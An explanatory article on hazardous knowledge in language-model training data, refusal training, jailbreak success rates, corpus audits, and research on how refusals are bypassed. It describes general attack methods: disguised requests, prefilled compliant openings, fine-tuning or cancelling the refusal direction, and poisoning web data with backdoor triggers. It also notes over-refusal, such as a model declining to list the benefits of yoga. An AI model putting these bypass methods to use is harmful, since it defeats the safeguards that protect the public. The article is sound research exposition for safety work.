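# Harmful knowledge in language model training data and the adversarial prompts that draw it out

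## How a language model learns dangerous facts and is then trained to withhold them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from trillions of words of web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. Some of that text contains knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, and a model can learn it. The most serious cases involve chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Developers usually train the model afterwards to refuse requests for such knowledge. Users keep finding prompts that get around the refusal, so developers have also added filters around the model and tried to remove the knowledge from it.

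### How a fact gets into a model

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters or weights. It takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Pretraining sets the parameters. The developer assembles a pretraining corpus, the very large body of text from which the model first learns, and runs through it in batches. After each batch an algorithm nudges the parameters in the direction that would have made the actual next tokens more probable. For a text of tokens x₁ to x_T, training lowers the quantity

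L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for the parameters. Nothing in this formula distinguishes a safe fact from a dangerous one. Any regularity that improves the predictions lowers L, and facts about the world improve them a good deal.

Invented facts make it easy to track how a model learns. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) made up 2,048 facts about things that do not exist, such as that Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks. For each fact, they had a language model write 200 to 300 short documents in the style of blog posts, advertisements or forum replies, all stating or implying the fact in different words. They then mixed these documents into ordinary training text. A small model (360 million parameters) that had seen none of the documents scored 34% on four-choice questions about the facts, where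 guessing would score 25%. The score rose steeply over the first 300 or so encounters with a fact and levelled off at 96% near 1,000. A thousand such documents contain about 20,000 tokens, and a training run for a model this size covers about 7 billion, so the model needed roughly three tokens in every million to learn a fact.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, observed the same process step by step. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and inserted invented passages ten times, 100 training steps apart. They tracked the log probability that the model gave to the phrase completing each invented fact. It jumped after every encounter and then fell, but not all the way back, so the gains accumulated. The share of the gain that remained fell linearly with the logarithm of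 the number of steps, which means that it reaches zero after a finite number of steps. Chang and colleagues infer that if the gap between appearances of a fact is longer than this, the model never learns it, however long pretraining lasts. Gains from word-for-word copies also faded faster than gains from paraphrases.

Models are much more likely to recall facts that appear often in their training data. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that in a later version of OLMo, after about 1.7 trillion tokens, the logarithm of a fact's frequency in the corpus had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled it. A model will therefore probably learn little from a hazardous detail on a single obscure page, but is likely to retain one that textbooks, journal articles and forums all repeat. The number of repetitions needed is not a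 fixed safety margin, however, because in the experiments of Chang and colleagues the model with 7 billion parameters gained more from each encounter with a fact than the one with 1 billion.

A model can also infer a fact that no training document states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers further trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on thousands of statements giving the distances between a place called only "City 50337" and known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres from it. The model could then identify City 50337 as Paris and name a food that people eat there. The experiment was motivated by a concern about dangerous knowledge. If someone deletes every explicit statement of a fact from a corpus, the remaining hints may be enough for a model to reconstruct it. The researchers also call the ability unreliable, particularly in smaller models and for complicated structures, and they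 leave open how much it matters in practice. The Paris result does not establish that a model can work out a laboratory protocol from hints in other text.

### Post-training, and where refusal comes from

A freshly pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with five more questions, as a web page might. Post-training turns it into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for a family of models whose data and intermediate versions are all public. Pretraining used far more data than post-training, covering up to 5.9 trillion tokens. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), the post-training mix held 2.1 million demonstrations and 150,000 preference pairs, of which one safety dataset supplied 10,957 demonstrations and 2,203 pairs. *Olmo 3* reports that the largest model took about 47 days of base training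 and about 9 days of post-training.

Developers first train the model on demonstrations, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The training data pair requests with good answers, and the model learns to predict the answers token by token, much as it did in pretraining. Some of these good answers are refusals. Suppose a developer wanted to keep the source of Arqous secret. The demonstrations would include many versions of the question, each followed by a polite refusal, and training would make a refusal the probable continuation of such questions. Training would not directly change the probability of "celery" in a soup recipe, because the demonstrations include no soup recipes.

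Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Olmo 3 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes one way to build pairs for refusal. The model writes three answers to each harmful request, and if these include both a refusal and an unsafe answer, the refusal is marked as chosen and the unsafe answer as rejected. This method can produce a pair only if the model can still write an unsafe answer to the request.

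In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grades can come from a system fitted to human preferences or from an AI judge that applies written principles. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. For a harmful request, a judge grades the response from g = 1, a refusal, to g = 5, complete help, and the model receives a reward of (5 − g)/4. For a harmless request, g measures helpfulness and the reward is (g − 1)/4. Without the reward for helpfulness, a model that refused everything would receive the maximum reward.

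These three steps make up most refusal training, which uses examples or rewards to make a model decline harmful requests. Latif and colleagues measured its effect across the released training stages of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. Demonstrations lowered this to 3.0% in the Instruct version, which answers without a long chain of reasoning. Preference training then raised the rate, and reinforcement learning lowered it again to 3.9%, though these later stages also train for mathematics, chat and much else. Another variant, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning on general tasks, gave unsafe answers 55.7% of the time. The variants differ in data and aims, so the difference in their rates cannot be attributed to one cause. An automated judge labelled one answer to each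 request, so the 3.9% figure measures how often the model complies when someone asks once, and is weak evidence of how it responds to someone who keeps trying.

All of this training targets behaviour. The reward depends on the model's reply, so a model that had lost the fact about celery would get the same reward as one that knew it and declined to tell. Training does change the parameters, so the model may lose some knowledge, but that is not the aim. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) that current safety training changes surface behaviour and leaves the underlying capabilities intact. To target the knowledge itself, a developer has to change the training corpus or try to erase the knowledge from the finished model.

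### Jailbreaks, success rates and uplift

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a model to give what its safeguards are meant to withhold. It may reword the request, split it into harmless-looking pieces, or place it inside some other context. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on a whole class of harmful requests. It matters more than a jailbreak that works on only one request, because a person planning something complicated has many questions and would otherwise need a new technique for each.

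Researchers usually report an attack success rate: the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests under attack, that yield a response judged harmful. The two denominators can give very different numbers. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A safeguard that fails 3% of the time per attempt then fails about 26% of the time against someone who tries ten times. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, states in a passage on malicious attacks that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. Independent attempts would need a success rate of only 7% each to produce that figure. (The passage deals in part with prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material that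 a model reads, so the number does not transfer directly to requests for weapons knowledge.)

An attack can succeed without helping anyone. Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with other resources, such as a search engine, a library or a knowledgeable friend. If every cookbook explained where Arqous comes from, a jailbreak that extracted the answer would count as a success but provide no uplift. Uplift also depends on whether the answer is correct and whether the person can act on it, and a judge can hardly determine either from a transcript.

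Much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it serves both legitimate work and harm. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of research on pathogens, which helps a model assist with vaccine development but might also help someone modify a dangerous pathogen. Developers therefore cannot simply delete all knowledge related to a dangerous topic or train models to refuse every question about it. Models that refuse too readily also refuse to answer ordinary medical questions.

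### Four places for a safeguard

A developer can intervene by changing the training data or the weights, training the model to refuse, or placing classifiers around it. The safeguards an attacker has to overcome depend on who runs the model. A hosted model stays on the developer's computers, and users send it prompts. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model, so an attacker can use adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training meant to restore or add a harmful capability.

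| Where the safeguard sits | What an attacker must do against a hosted model | What an attacker must do against an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Data: the developer filters dangerous texts out of the corpus | Supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, or get the model to infer it from what remains | The same, or collect the missing texts and fine-tune the model on them |
| Weights: the developer erases chosen knowledge after pretraining | Find a prompt that still reaches the knowledge, or supply it | Fine-tune the model until the knowledge returns |
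| Refusal: the developer trains the model to decline | Find a jailbreak | Find a jailbreak without anyone watching, or fine-tune the refusal away |
| Classifiers: separate models screen prompts and answers | Get the prompt and the answer past the screen as well as past the refusal | Run the model without the classifiers |

Filtering the data is the only one of these methods that keeps the knowledge from entering the model, and at least one group has trained a model without dual-use biology texts to test how well this works. Because the knowledge is dual-use, a filter that removes all the risky biology removes useful biology too. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. It could be more precise than filtering, and it spares the developer a second pretraining run. The Frontier Model Forum warns, though, that fine-tuning on a small dataset may bring the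 knowledge back, and that a model may regenerate it from related material. A safeguard's tamper resistance is how much adversarial fine-tuning it can withstand.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, fine-tuning a model on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo its refusal training. A hosted model is better protected against this because its users normally cannot change its parameters. A developer that sells fine-tuning as a service, however, must also screen its customers' training data.

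Safety classifiers are separate models that block prompts and answers they classify as dangerous, adding a barrier that does not depend on the main model's behaviour. An attacker can try to evade them by splitting a request into steps that look harmless or spreading it over several accounts. The developer of a hosted model can respond by keeping logs and closing accounts. Developers now combine these measures, a strategy that the *International AI Safety Report* calls defence-in-depth. The layers help most when they fail on different prompts. A disguised prompt that gets past the main model's refusal training may well get past the classifier too, so multiplying the two failure rates could underestimate how often both fail.

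Most of the safeguards disappear when a model's weights are open. Latif and colleagues note that users of open models can't be assumed to run guardrails, and a user with bad intentions has every reason to leave them off. Only the developer's changes to the training data or the weights come with the download in a form that could resist fine-tuning. The *International AI Safety Report* puts open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so the gap in capability is only limited reassurance.

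Most models in use have dangerous knowledge in their parameters, and developers rely on refusals and classifiers to keep users from getting it. How well does this work against a determined user who will rephrase a request hundreds of times, share what works with others and, if they have the weights, retrain the model?

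## What audits find in web training data

Many large pretraining corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplied about 80% of the training data for OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. C4 and FineWeb are versions of Common Crawl with duplicates, poor-quality pages and some offensive pages removed. Nobody can read trillions of words, so auditors either have a model label a sample of pages or build a search engine over the corpus. Most auditors have looked for offensive or illegal content, which overlaps only slightly with knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

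### Three million labelled pages

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) examined 1 million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. It covered five harms: hate and violence, ideological harm (such as misinformation and conspiracy theories), sexual content, illegal activities and self-inflicted harm. Each page is classed as safe, topical or toxic for each harm. A topical page discusses the harm, as a news report, a clinical guideline or a tutorial on ethical hacking might. A toxic page promotes the harm or is itself harmful, like a detailed guide to financial fraud. Many earlier tools had only two labels, safe and toxic, so they could put an article on preventing suicide in the same class as one encouraging it.

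GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, labelled the pages using a long prompt with guidelines and worked examples. To check the prompt, two experts independently labelled 491 pages and discussed their disagreements. The experts agreed with 87% of the prompt's toxic labels (its precision), and the prompt caught 79% of the pages they considered toxic (its recall), compared with 51% for Perspective API, an existing toxicity scorer. The prompt caught only 57% of the pages with toxic ideological harm and 61% of those with hate and violence, where it had trouble with news reports that quote hateful statements without endorsing them. The team chose the test pages to cover every harm, and about a third were toxic, so the error rates do not transfer directly to random web pages.

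The prompt gave these shares for the 3 million pages:

| Label | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Toxic: ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Toxic: sexual content | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Toxic in any category | 4.1% | 2.11% | 3.9% |
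| Topical in any category | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

(The categories add up to more than the totals because a page can belong to several.)

Cleaning mainly reduced sexual content. Hate and misinformation make up a larger share of both cleaned corpora than of the raw crawl, and the share of toxic pages about self-harm is nearly twice as high in FineWeb. Mendu and colleagues point out that quality filters remove many shopping sites, so news, health and law make up more of what remains. That explains the rise in topical pages and probably some of the rise in toxic ones. A developer who selects better-written pages therefore gets a corpus with less pornography, but not necessarily less of the other harmful content. These findings cover only English pages.

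A developer who wanted to filter a whole corpus this way would need a cheaper model than GPT-4o. The team trained HarmFormer, a classifier with 149 million parameters, on about 253,000 of the labelled pages. It reads up to 1,024 tokens of a page and labels the page safe, topical or toxic for each of the five harms. On held-out pages its precision P was 0.88 and its recall R was 0.81, which gives an F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), of 0.85. The F1 score fell to 0.51 for hate and violence. The labels on the held-out pages also came from the GPT-4o prompt, so these scores measure how well HarmFormer reproduces the prompt's labels, including its mistakes. On a separate set of sentences that OpenAI had labelled and published, HarmFormer scored 0.73 and the prompt scored 0.80.

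Mendu and colleagues also gave the openings of 10,376 web snippets to six pretrained models that had not been through assistant training, and labelled the output. After a toxic opening, the result was toxic 76% of the time, but this figure is inflated because the label covered the opening as well as the continuation. After an opening that was not toxic, the models wrote toxic continuations about 12% of the time. This rate would be too high as an estimate for ordinary use, because the team cut each snippet at the point most likely to provoke a toxic continuation.

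### Searching the whole corpus

A random sample of a million pages is large enough to estimate a share of 4%, but it is much less reliable for finding rare documents. If a corpus of N documents contains k of a particular kind, the chance that a random sample of n documents includes none of them is about (1 − n/N)ᵏ. If there are 250 such documents in a corpus of 500 million, a sample of a million misses all of them about 61% of the time. Rare documents matter because a small model can learn a fact from a few hundred exposures to it.

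In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) indexed the German, French, Italian and Swiss German parts of FineWeb-2, a multilingual relative of FineWeb. They used the version that the SwissAI project had filtered for training its own model, and indexed all of the text, about 1.5 terabytes, rather than a sample. The index lists the documents that contain each word and the word's positions in them, so users can search for an exact phrase, a misspelt word or a combination of terms without rereading the corpus, and see the matching passages with their web addresses.

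An auditor can use this to find a small cluster of pages and see which sites they came from, or to check whether a passage a model produced was in its training text. Searching the small Swiss German part for a 300-word passage took about a tenth of a second. Searches that tolerate misspellings averaged about 3.5 seconds on the German part, which is over the two-second limit claimed in the abstract but still fast enough for an audit.

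The main limitation is that a search finds only what someone thought to look for, and someone still has to read the hits. Altemir Marinas and colleagues searched part of an educational selection from FineWeb for the phrase "vaccines cause autism". The top results included a page claiming that Japanese data proved the link, a report that a court had rejected it, and a blog post that asked the question and answered "No". Counting the hits would not distinguish between these pages.

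The same group later scaled up the method. In *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) indexed 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens used to train Apertus, the SwissAI project's open family of models. Indexing and searching took less than 0.1% of the computing power used for training, so a developer who already holds the data can't plausibly claim that searching it would take too much computing power.

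### Why word lists fail in both directions

Corpus makers have often relied on lists of forbidden words, including a public list of obscene words used to clean C4. Suppose a developer tried to keep the source of Arqous, the invented spice made from celery, out of a corpus by deleting every page containing the word "Arqous". The filter would remove restaurant reviews that mention the spice without giving its source, and keep a botany paper that describes the extraction in full but calls the product a celery concentrate.

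Both mistakes occur with real lists. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues searched their index for the entries in a multilingual dictionary of slurs and abusive language, and the most frequent matches included words meaning "dying" and "killing". They conclude that removing every page with such common words would badly damage the model. Filtering with these lists could also remove medical pages meant to prevent self-harm, because those pages have to name it.

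Keyword filters also miss harmful pages. Mendu and colleagues found toxic sexual content on 0.5% of C4 pages and 0.9% of FineWeb pages, even though both corpora had been through keyword filtering. Much of it consisted of suggestive descriptions of people. *Safety Pretraining* (2025), which proposes new ways of cleaning corpora, likewise reports that toxic text survives filters based on web addresses and bad words. Misinformation is even harder to catch with a word list because it uses the same vocabulary as accurate reporting. The list of obscene words also covers some languages much less than others, with 403 entries for English and 14 for Filipino. Adding words to a list catches more harmful pages but deletes more harmless ones, so a developer can't fix both errors by adjusting the list alone.

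A trained classifier can take context into account, but alarming vocabulary may still mislead it. It might, for instance, flag a safety data sheet, which explains how to handle a hazardous chemical, as harmful. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier on a sample of about 500 million documents from Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. The classifier scores documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). Documents scoring 3 or more, which the researchers treated as harmful, held 5.5% of the tokens. That share depends on the cut-off and includes the classifier's mistakes. The percentages from Mendu and colleagues need the same caution, although that team had at least tested its prompt against human labels.

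### Dangerous knowledge in respectable text

Even a perfect toxicity classifier would not show how much dangerous knowledge the data contains. A journal article on how a pathogen spreads is polite, accurate and legal, but it may contain the dual-use knowledge that worries biosecurity experts. None of the five harms in the Microsoft audit covers such an article. The closest is illegal activities, where smuggling and hacking were prominent topics, and a labeller following the taxonomy would probably mark the article safe. Selecting for quality could increase the share of such text, since a filter that favours educational pages would probably keep a well-written page on virology or chemistry.

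A limited search of the research literature found no audit that measures dual-use technical knowledge directly. The closest is a word count by Altemir Mariñas and colleagues, who searched the Apertus data for 17 chemical terms from a book on chemical weapons. About 3 million English documents contained at least one of the terms, as did about 1.5 million documents in seven other European languages.

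Most of these hits came from common chemicals with many ordinary uses, and the researchers expect that most mentions have nothing to do with making weapons. Rare terms that they consider specific to weapons also appeared in substantial numbers outside English, so a developer who filtered only English text would miss those mentions. The researchers reported counts instead of percentages because earlier work suggests that a model's knowledge of something depends on how often it appears in the corpus, regardless of its share of the total.

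Counting names can't distinguish a history of the First World War from a laboratory procedure. An adequate audit would need experts to judge how specific and accurate the documents are, and whether several harmless-looking ones are dangerous in combination. It would also have to account for models inferring facts that no document states, as GPT-3.5 did with Paris. Publishing detailed results could be risky, since a ranked list of the most hazardous documents in an open corpus would help people looking to misuse them. Developers who filter biology or other CBRN material out of their training data have had to build classifiers to do it, but choosing what to remove differs from measuring what a corpus contains.

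Testing a finished model gives some indirect evidence about its training data. *Apertus* (2025) argues that an openly released model cannot rely on refusal alone, so its training data must leave it unable to give harmful answers. When the developers showed the model instructions, in several languages, for improvised weapons that experts regard as a concern and asked it to predict the outcome, it gave generic danger warnings and never identified the weapons use. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that candidate models for the next version gave no useful dual-use information in the test cases, even after the developers had removed the models' tendency to refuse.

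That is mildly reassuring, and it fits the view that millions of mentions may not add up to usable knowledge. But the developers chose the test cases themselves, and failing to get an answer is weak evidence that no prompt or fine-tuning would produce one. A weaker model may also fail because it is bad at chemistry in general, in which case its failure is little evidence of what a stronger model could learn from the same corpus.

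### What developers disclose

Outsiders could run these searches only because the corpora are public. Apertus and Olmo 3 are unusual in having public training data. Apertus's developers have also published the code that prepares the data, including the steps that remove sites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, mask email addresses and filter toxic text in nine languages. Outside researchers can therefore measure the effect of a particular choice they disagree with.

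Developers of most widely used models disclose only broad information about their data sources, according to Altemir Mariñas and colleagues. A developer that reports only "web data" may have removed a particular site, kept ten copies of it or added a licensed collection of scientific journals. Percentages for Common Crawl or FineWeb are therefore only a rough guide to what closed models learned from. An outsider can question the finished model, but can't tell from a refusal whether the model has the knowledge.

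*Safety Pretraining* suggests a standard "data safety report card" for every new corpus. The card would show the distribution of safety scores across documents and how often phrases from various harm categories occur per million tokens. Developers could publish the card without releasing the corpus, so companies that treat their data as a trade secret might accept it. However, the proposed card measures toxicity and would need an extra category to cover dual-use science.

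### Text that someone plants on purpose

Training on the open web carries a second danger because anyone can publish there. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents online, hoping that a developer will train a model on them and the model will learn an unwanted behaviour. The attacker often wants to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. An ordinary test will miss the backdoor unless it happens to include that phrase.

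*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%, which would make large models very hard to poison. A team from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the training text. The larger models were trained on proportionally more clean text, up to 260 billion tokens. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount of text, and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

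The trigger was supposed to make a model produce gibberish. The researchers measured this by comparing the perplexity of the model's output, roughly how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. A hundred documents were not enough, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, and the models still wrote normally when the trigger was absent. For the largest model, those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text. If an attack required 0.1%, the attacker would have to plant 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many.

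Larger models seem to make up for the dilution by learning more from each example, as the larger OLMo model did with invented facts. Souly and colleagues also poisoned the data for fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, so that a trigger made the model comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

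A sampled audit could easily miss a set of 250 documents, and planted text need not contain any word that a filter would catch. Still, the pretraining result covers a narrow case. The backdoor produced only gibberish, a nuisance that the researchers chose because they could measure it during pretraining. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, and earlier studies of that question are inconclusive. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. More complicated behaviour may take more documents to teach, and the largest model in the pretraining experiment was small compared with commercial systems.

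## What refusal training changes in a model, and what it leaves in place

A language model samples each token of its answer from the probabilities it computes. The same request can therefore produce many different answers, and one refusal does not show that the model would refuse again. Many tests of refusal training sample only one answer per request. Two models that refuse the same hundred requests in such a test get the same score, even if one would comply on a fifth of further attempts and the other almost never would.

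### The probability behind a refusal

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, measured the paths that such a test misses. Harmful reachability is the total probability of all continuations that a judge labels harmful. For a prompt x, a model M and continuations y of L tokens,

H_L(x) = Σ p_M(y₁, …, y_L | x), summed over all y for which J(x, y) = 1

where J is the judge, which returns 1 for a harmful continuation and 0 for any other. The probability of a continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If H_L is 0.2, one in five answers sampled from the model would count as harmful within L tokens.

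Nobody can compute the whole sum, because 50,000 possible tokens give about 4 × 10³⁷ continuations of eight tokens. Kapoor and colleagues approximate it with a bounded tree. Starting from the prompt, their program keeps the most likely next tokens until they cover a share α of the probability, but never more than k of them. It then does the same after each token it has kept, down to a depth of L. With their reported settings of α = 0.99, k = 2 and L = 8, a tree has at most 2⁸ = 256 complete paths. A judge model labels each path, and the program adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones. The program assigns the probability of the discarded tokens to an "unknown" outcome, so the result is a lower bound on the full sum with the same judge.

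Suppose a developer has trained a model not to reveal the source of Arqous, the invented celery spice, and a user asks what the source is. The following tree has k = 2, only two steps, and made-up probabilities. The answer begins with "I" (0.6) or "Arqous" (0.3), and the tree omits every other opening (0.1).

| Start of the answer | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't" (tell you that) | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | Refusal |
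| "I believe" (it comes from celery) | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | Harmful |
| "Arqous comes" (from celery) | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | Harmful |
| "Arqous is" (a trade secret) | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | Harmless |
| All discarded branches | 0.19 | Unknown |

Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, produces "I can't" every time, so a test that used it would record only refusals. But the harmful paths have a total probability of 0.30, or as much as 0.49 if all the discarded branches are harmful too. If the model samples its answers instead, a user who asks once has at least a 30% chance of getting the secret, and one who asks ten times has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of getting it at least once.

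The study tested four open-weight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful requests on subjects such as malware, fraud, physical harm and disinformation. The team also applied 18 standard disguises, such as fictional framing, to the requests and took the highest reachability among them.

| Model | Harmful answers, greedy decoding | Harmful reachability, plain request | Harmful reachability, worst of 18 disguises |
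|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0% | 0.211 | 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0% | 0.004 | 0.907 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0% | 0.004 | 0.906 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 0.002 | 0.144 |

The four models' harmful reachability on plain requests differs by two orders of magnitude, even though their greedy answers are equally safe. The gap is entirely due to Mistral, as the other three are within a factor of two of each other. Disguising the requests changes the ranking. Both Qwen models give harmful answers very little probability when they refuse a plain request, but more than the other two models when the request is disguised, so low reachability on plain requests doesn't guarantee safety either.

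To test whether an eight-token opening is a good guide to the rest of an answer, Kapoor and colleagues took 30 of the requests in all 18 disguises, sampled 100 answers to each of the 540 prompts, and had a different judge count the harmful ones. The rank correlation between reachability and the share of harmful answers ranged from 0.53 for Llama to 0.73 for the larger Qwen model. Reachability is a useful but rough predictor of what the models go on to write.

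Still, eight tokens leave room for little more than an agreeable first sentence. A judge that labels this sentence harmful is measuring whether the model has started to comply, and the rest of the answer could be wrong or useless. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, which is also one of the models under test, and a different judge would give different numbers. All four models are small and date from 2024, so the figures should not be read as estimates for current commercial systems. Ordinary tests also reveal some of Mistral's weakness. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used another set of harmful requests and found that the same Mistral model withstood only 65.0% of them in plain form, compared with 97.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and 96.9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

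### Alignment a few tokens deep

A 2024 study of earlier models offers an explanation for how so much harmful probability can remain next to a refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the pretrained and the refusal-trained versions of Llama 2 (from Meta) and Gemma (from Google). They took harmful answers to 330 requests and measured, at each position k in an answer, how far the two versions differed in their predictions for the next token:

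D_k = Σ_v π_aligned(v | x, y_<k) · log [π_aligned(v | x, y_<k) / π_base(v | x, y_<k)]

Here v runs over all possible tokens and y_<k is the answer up to that point. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two versions make identical predictions. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Once a harmful answer had begun, the refusal-trained model continued it much as the pretrained model would have. The researchers call this shallow safety alignment.

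Ordinary tests can miss how little refusal training has changed a model. In an extreme case, a model could give the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0, but give the rest of the answer a probability of 1 once that token is in place. The probability of the whole answer is 0 × 1 = 0, so the model refuses every time, although training has changed its behaviour at only one position.

The first few words of an answer strongly influence whether the rest is harmful. Pretrained Llama 2, without any refusal training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but the rate fell to 2.1% when the researchers made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For pretrained Gemma it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Text on the web seldom follows such an apology with the thing the writer has just declined to give, and a model learns that pattern in pretraining. Refusal training can therefore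 succeed just by making the apology likely. A harmful opening has the opposite effect. The refusal-trained Llama 2 almost never complied with a plain harmful request, but when its answer began with the first five tokens of a harmful reply, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, and after 40 such tokens, 57.0% of the time.

Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data, which gives the model little practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer. People who write demonstrations do not write answers that start to help and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is graded on its own answers, and once it has learned to open with an apology, it hardly ever produces the harmful openings that would lower its reward.

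Shallow changes are also easy to reverse. When the team fine-tuned the refusal-trained Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six parameter updates. The predictions for the first few tokens changed most. A small model must see an invented fact hundreds of times to learn it, so six updates can hardly have taught Llama 2 the subject matter of the 330 varied test requests. Most of the information in its answers must already have been in the parameters.

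Llama 2 came out in 2023, but newer models have the same weakness. In tests by Hu and colleagues, the share of harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B withstood fell from 97.9% to 24.8% when the model was given a compliant opening for its answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 96.9% to 39.8%.

### Refusal as a direction in the activations

Other researchers have looked for refusal inside the network. Each layer of a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand, called activations. Researchers can treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Some directions in that space correspond to properties of the text, such as its language or sentiment.

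Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found a single direction for refusal in each model's internal activations. Cancelling that direction made the models comply with many harmful requests that they normally refused, but had little effect on their other abilities. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. One model, asked for the benefits of yoga, replied that it could not provide them because yoga might be dangerous.

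Cancelling one direction made the model answer harmful requests, so refusal training had not erased what it needed to answer them. The result is weaker evidence that technical knowledge in particular remained. One of the published examples is a defamatory article about a politician, which a model can write without hazardous knowledge if it is willing to, and the judge that labelled the answers as unsafe did not check whether they were correct.

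Later work complicates the idea that a single direction controls refusal. According to *Minionese*, a 2026 study of model safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that families of directions, arranged in cones, can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 sets of refusals and finds a different direction for each. The directions for safety refusals are closer to one another than to those for refusals of requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities. All 11 sets share a core of internal features, and each category also has its own features that shape the style of the refusal.

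Refusal also develops as the model reads the prompt. Hu and colleagues took 40 pairs of prompts that differed in a key word, such as a question about making a bomb and the same question about a cake. They copied activations from the harmful prompt into the harmless one, a few layers at a time, and recorded where this made the model refuse. The effect just after the harmful word was strongest in the middle layers. It was weaker at the end of the prompt, where many earlier studies had looked for the refusal direction. A single refusal direction is therefore a simplification, though the newer studies do not contradict the finding that changing it switches refusal on or off.

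*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes a correction that matters more for what refusal training leaves in place. In three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it identifies a signal of harmfulness at the last token of the user's request and a separate signal of refusal a few tokens later, at the end of the formatting that follows the request. In Llama 2, the directions of these two signals are nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

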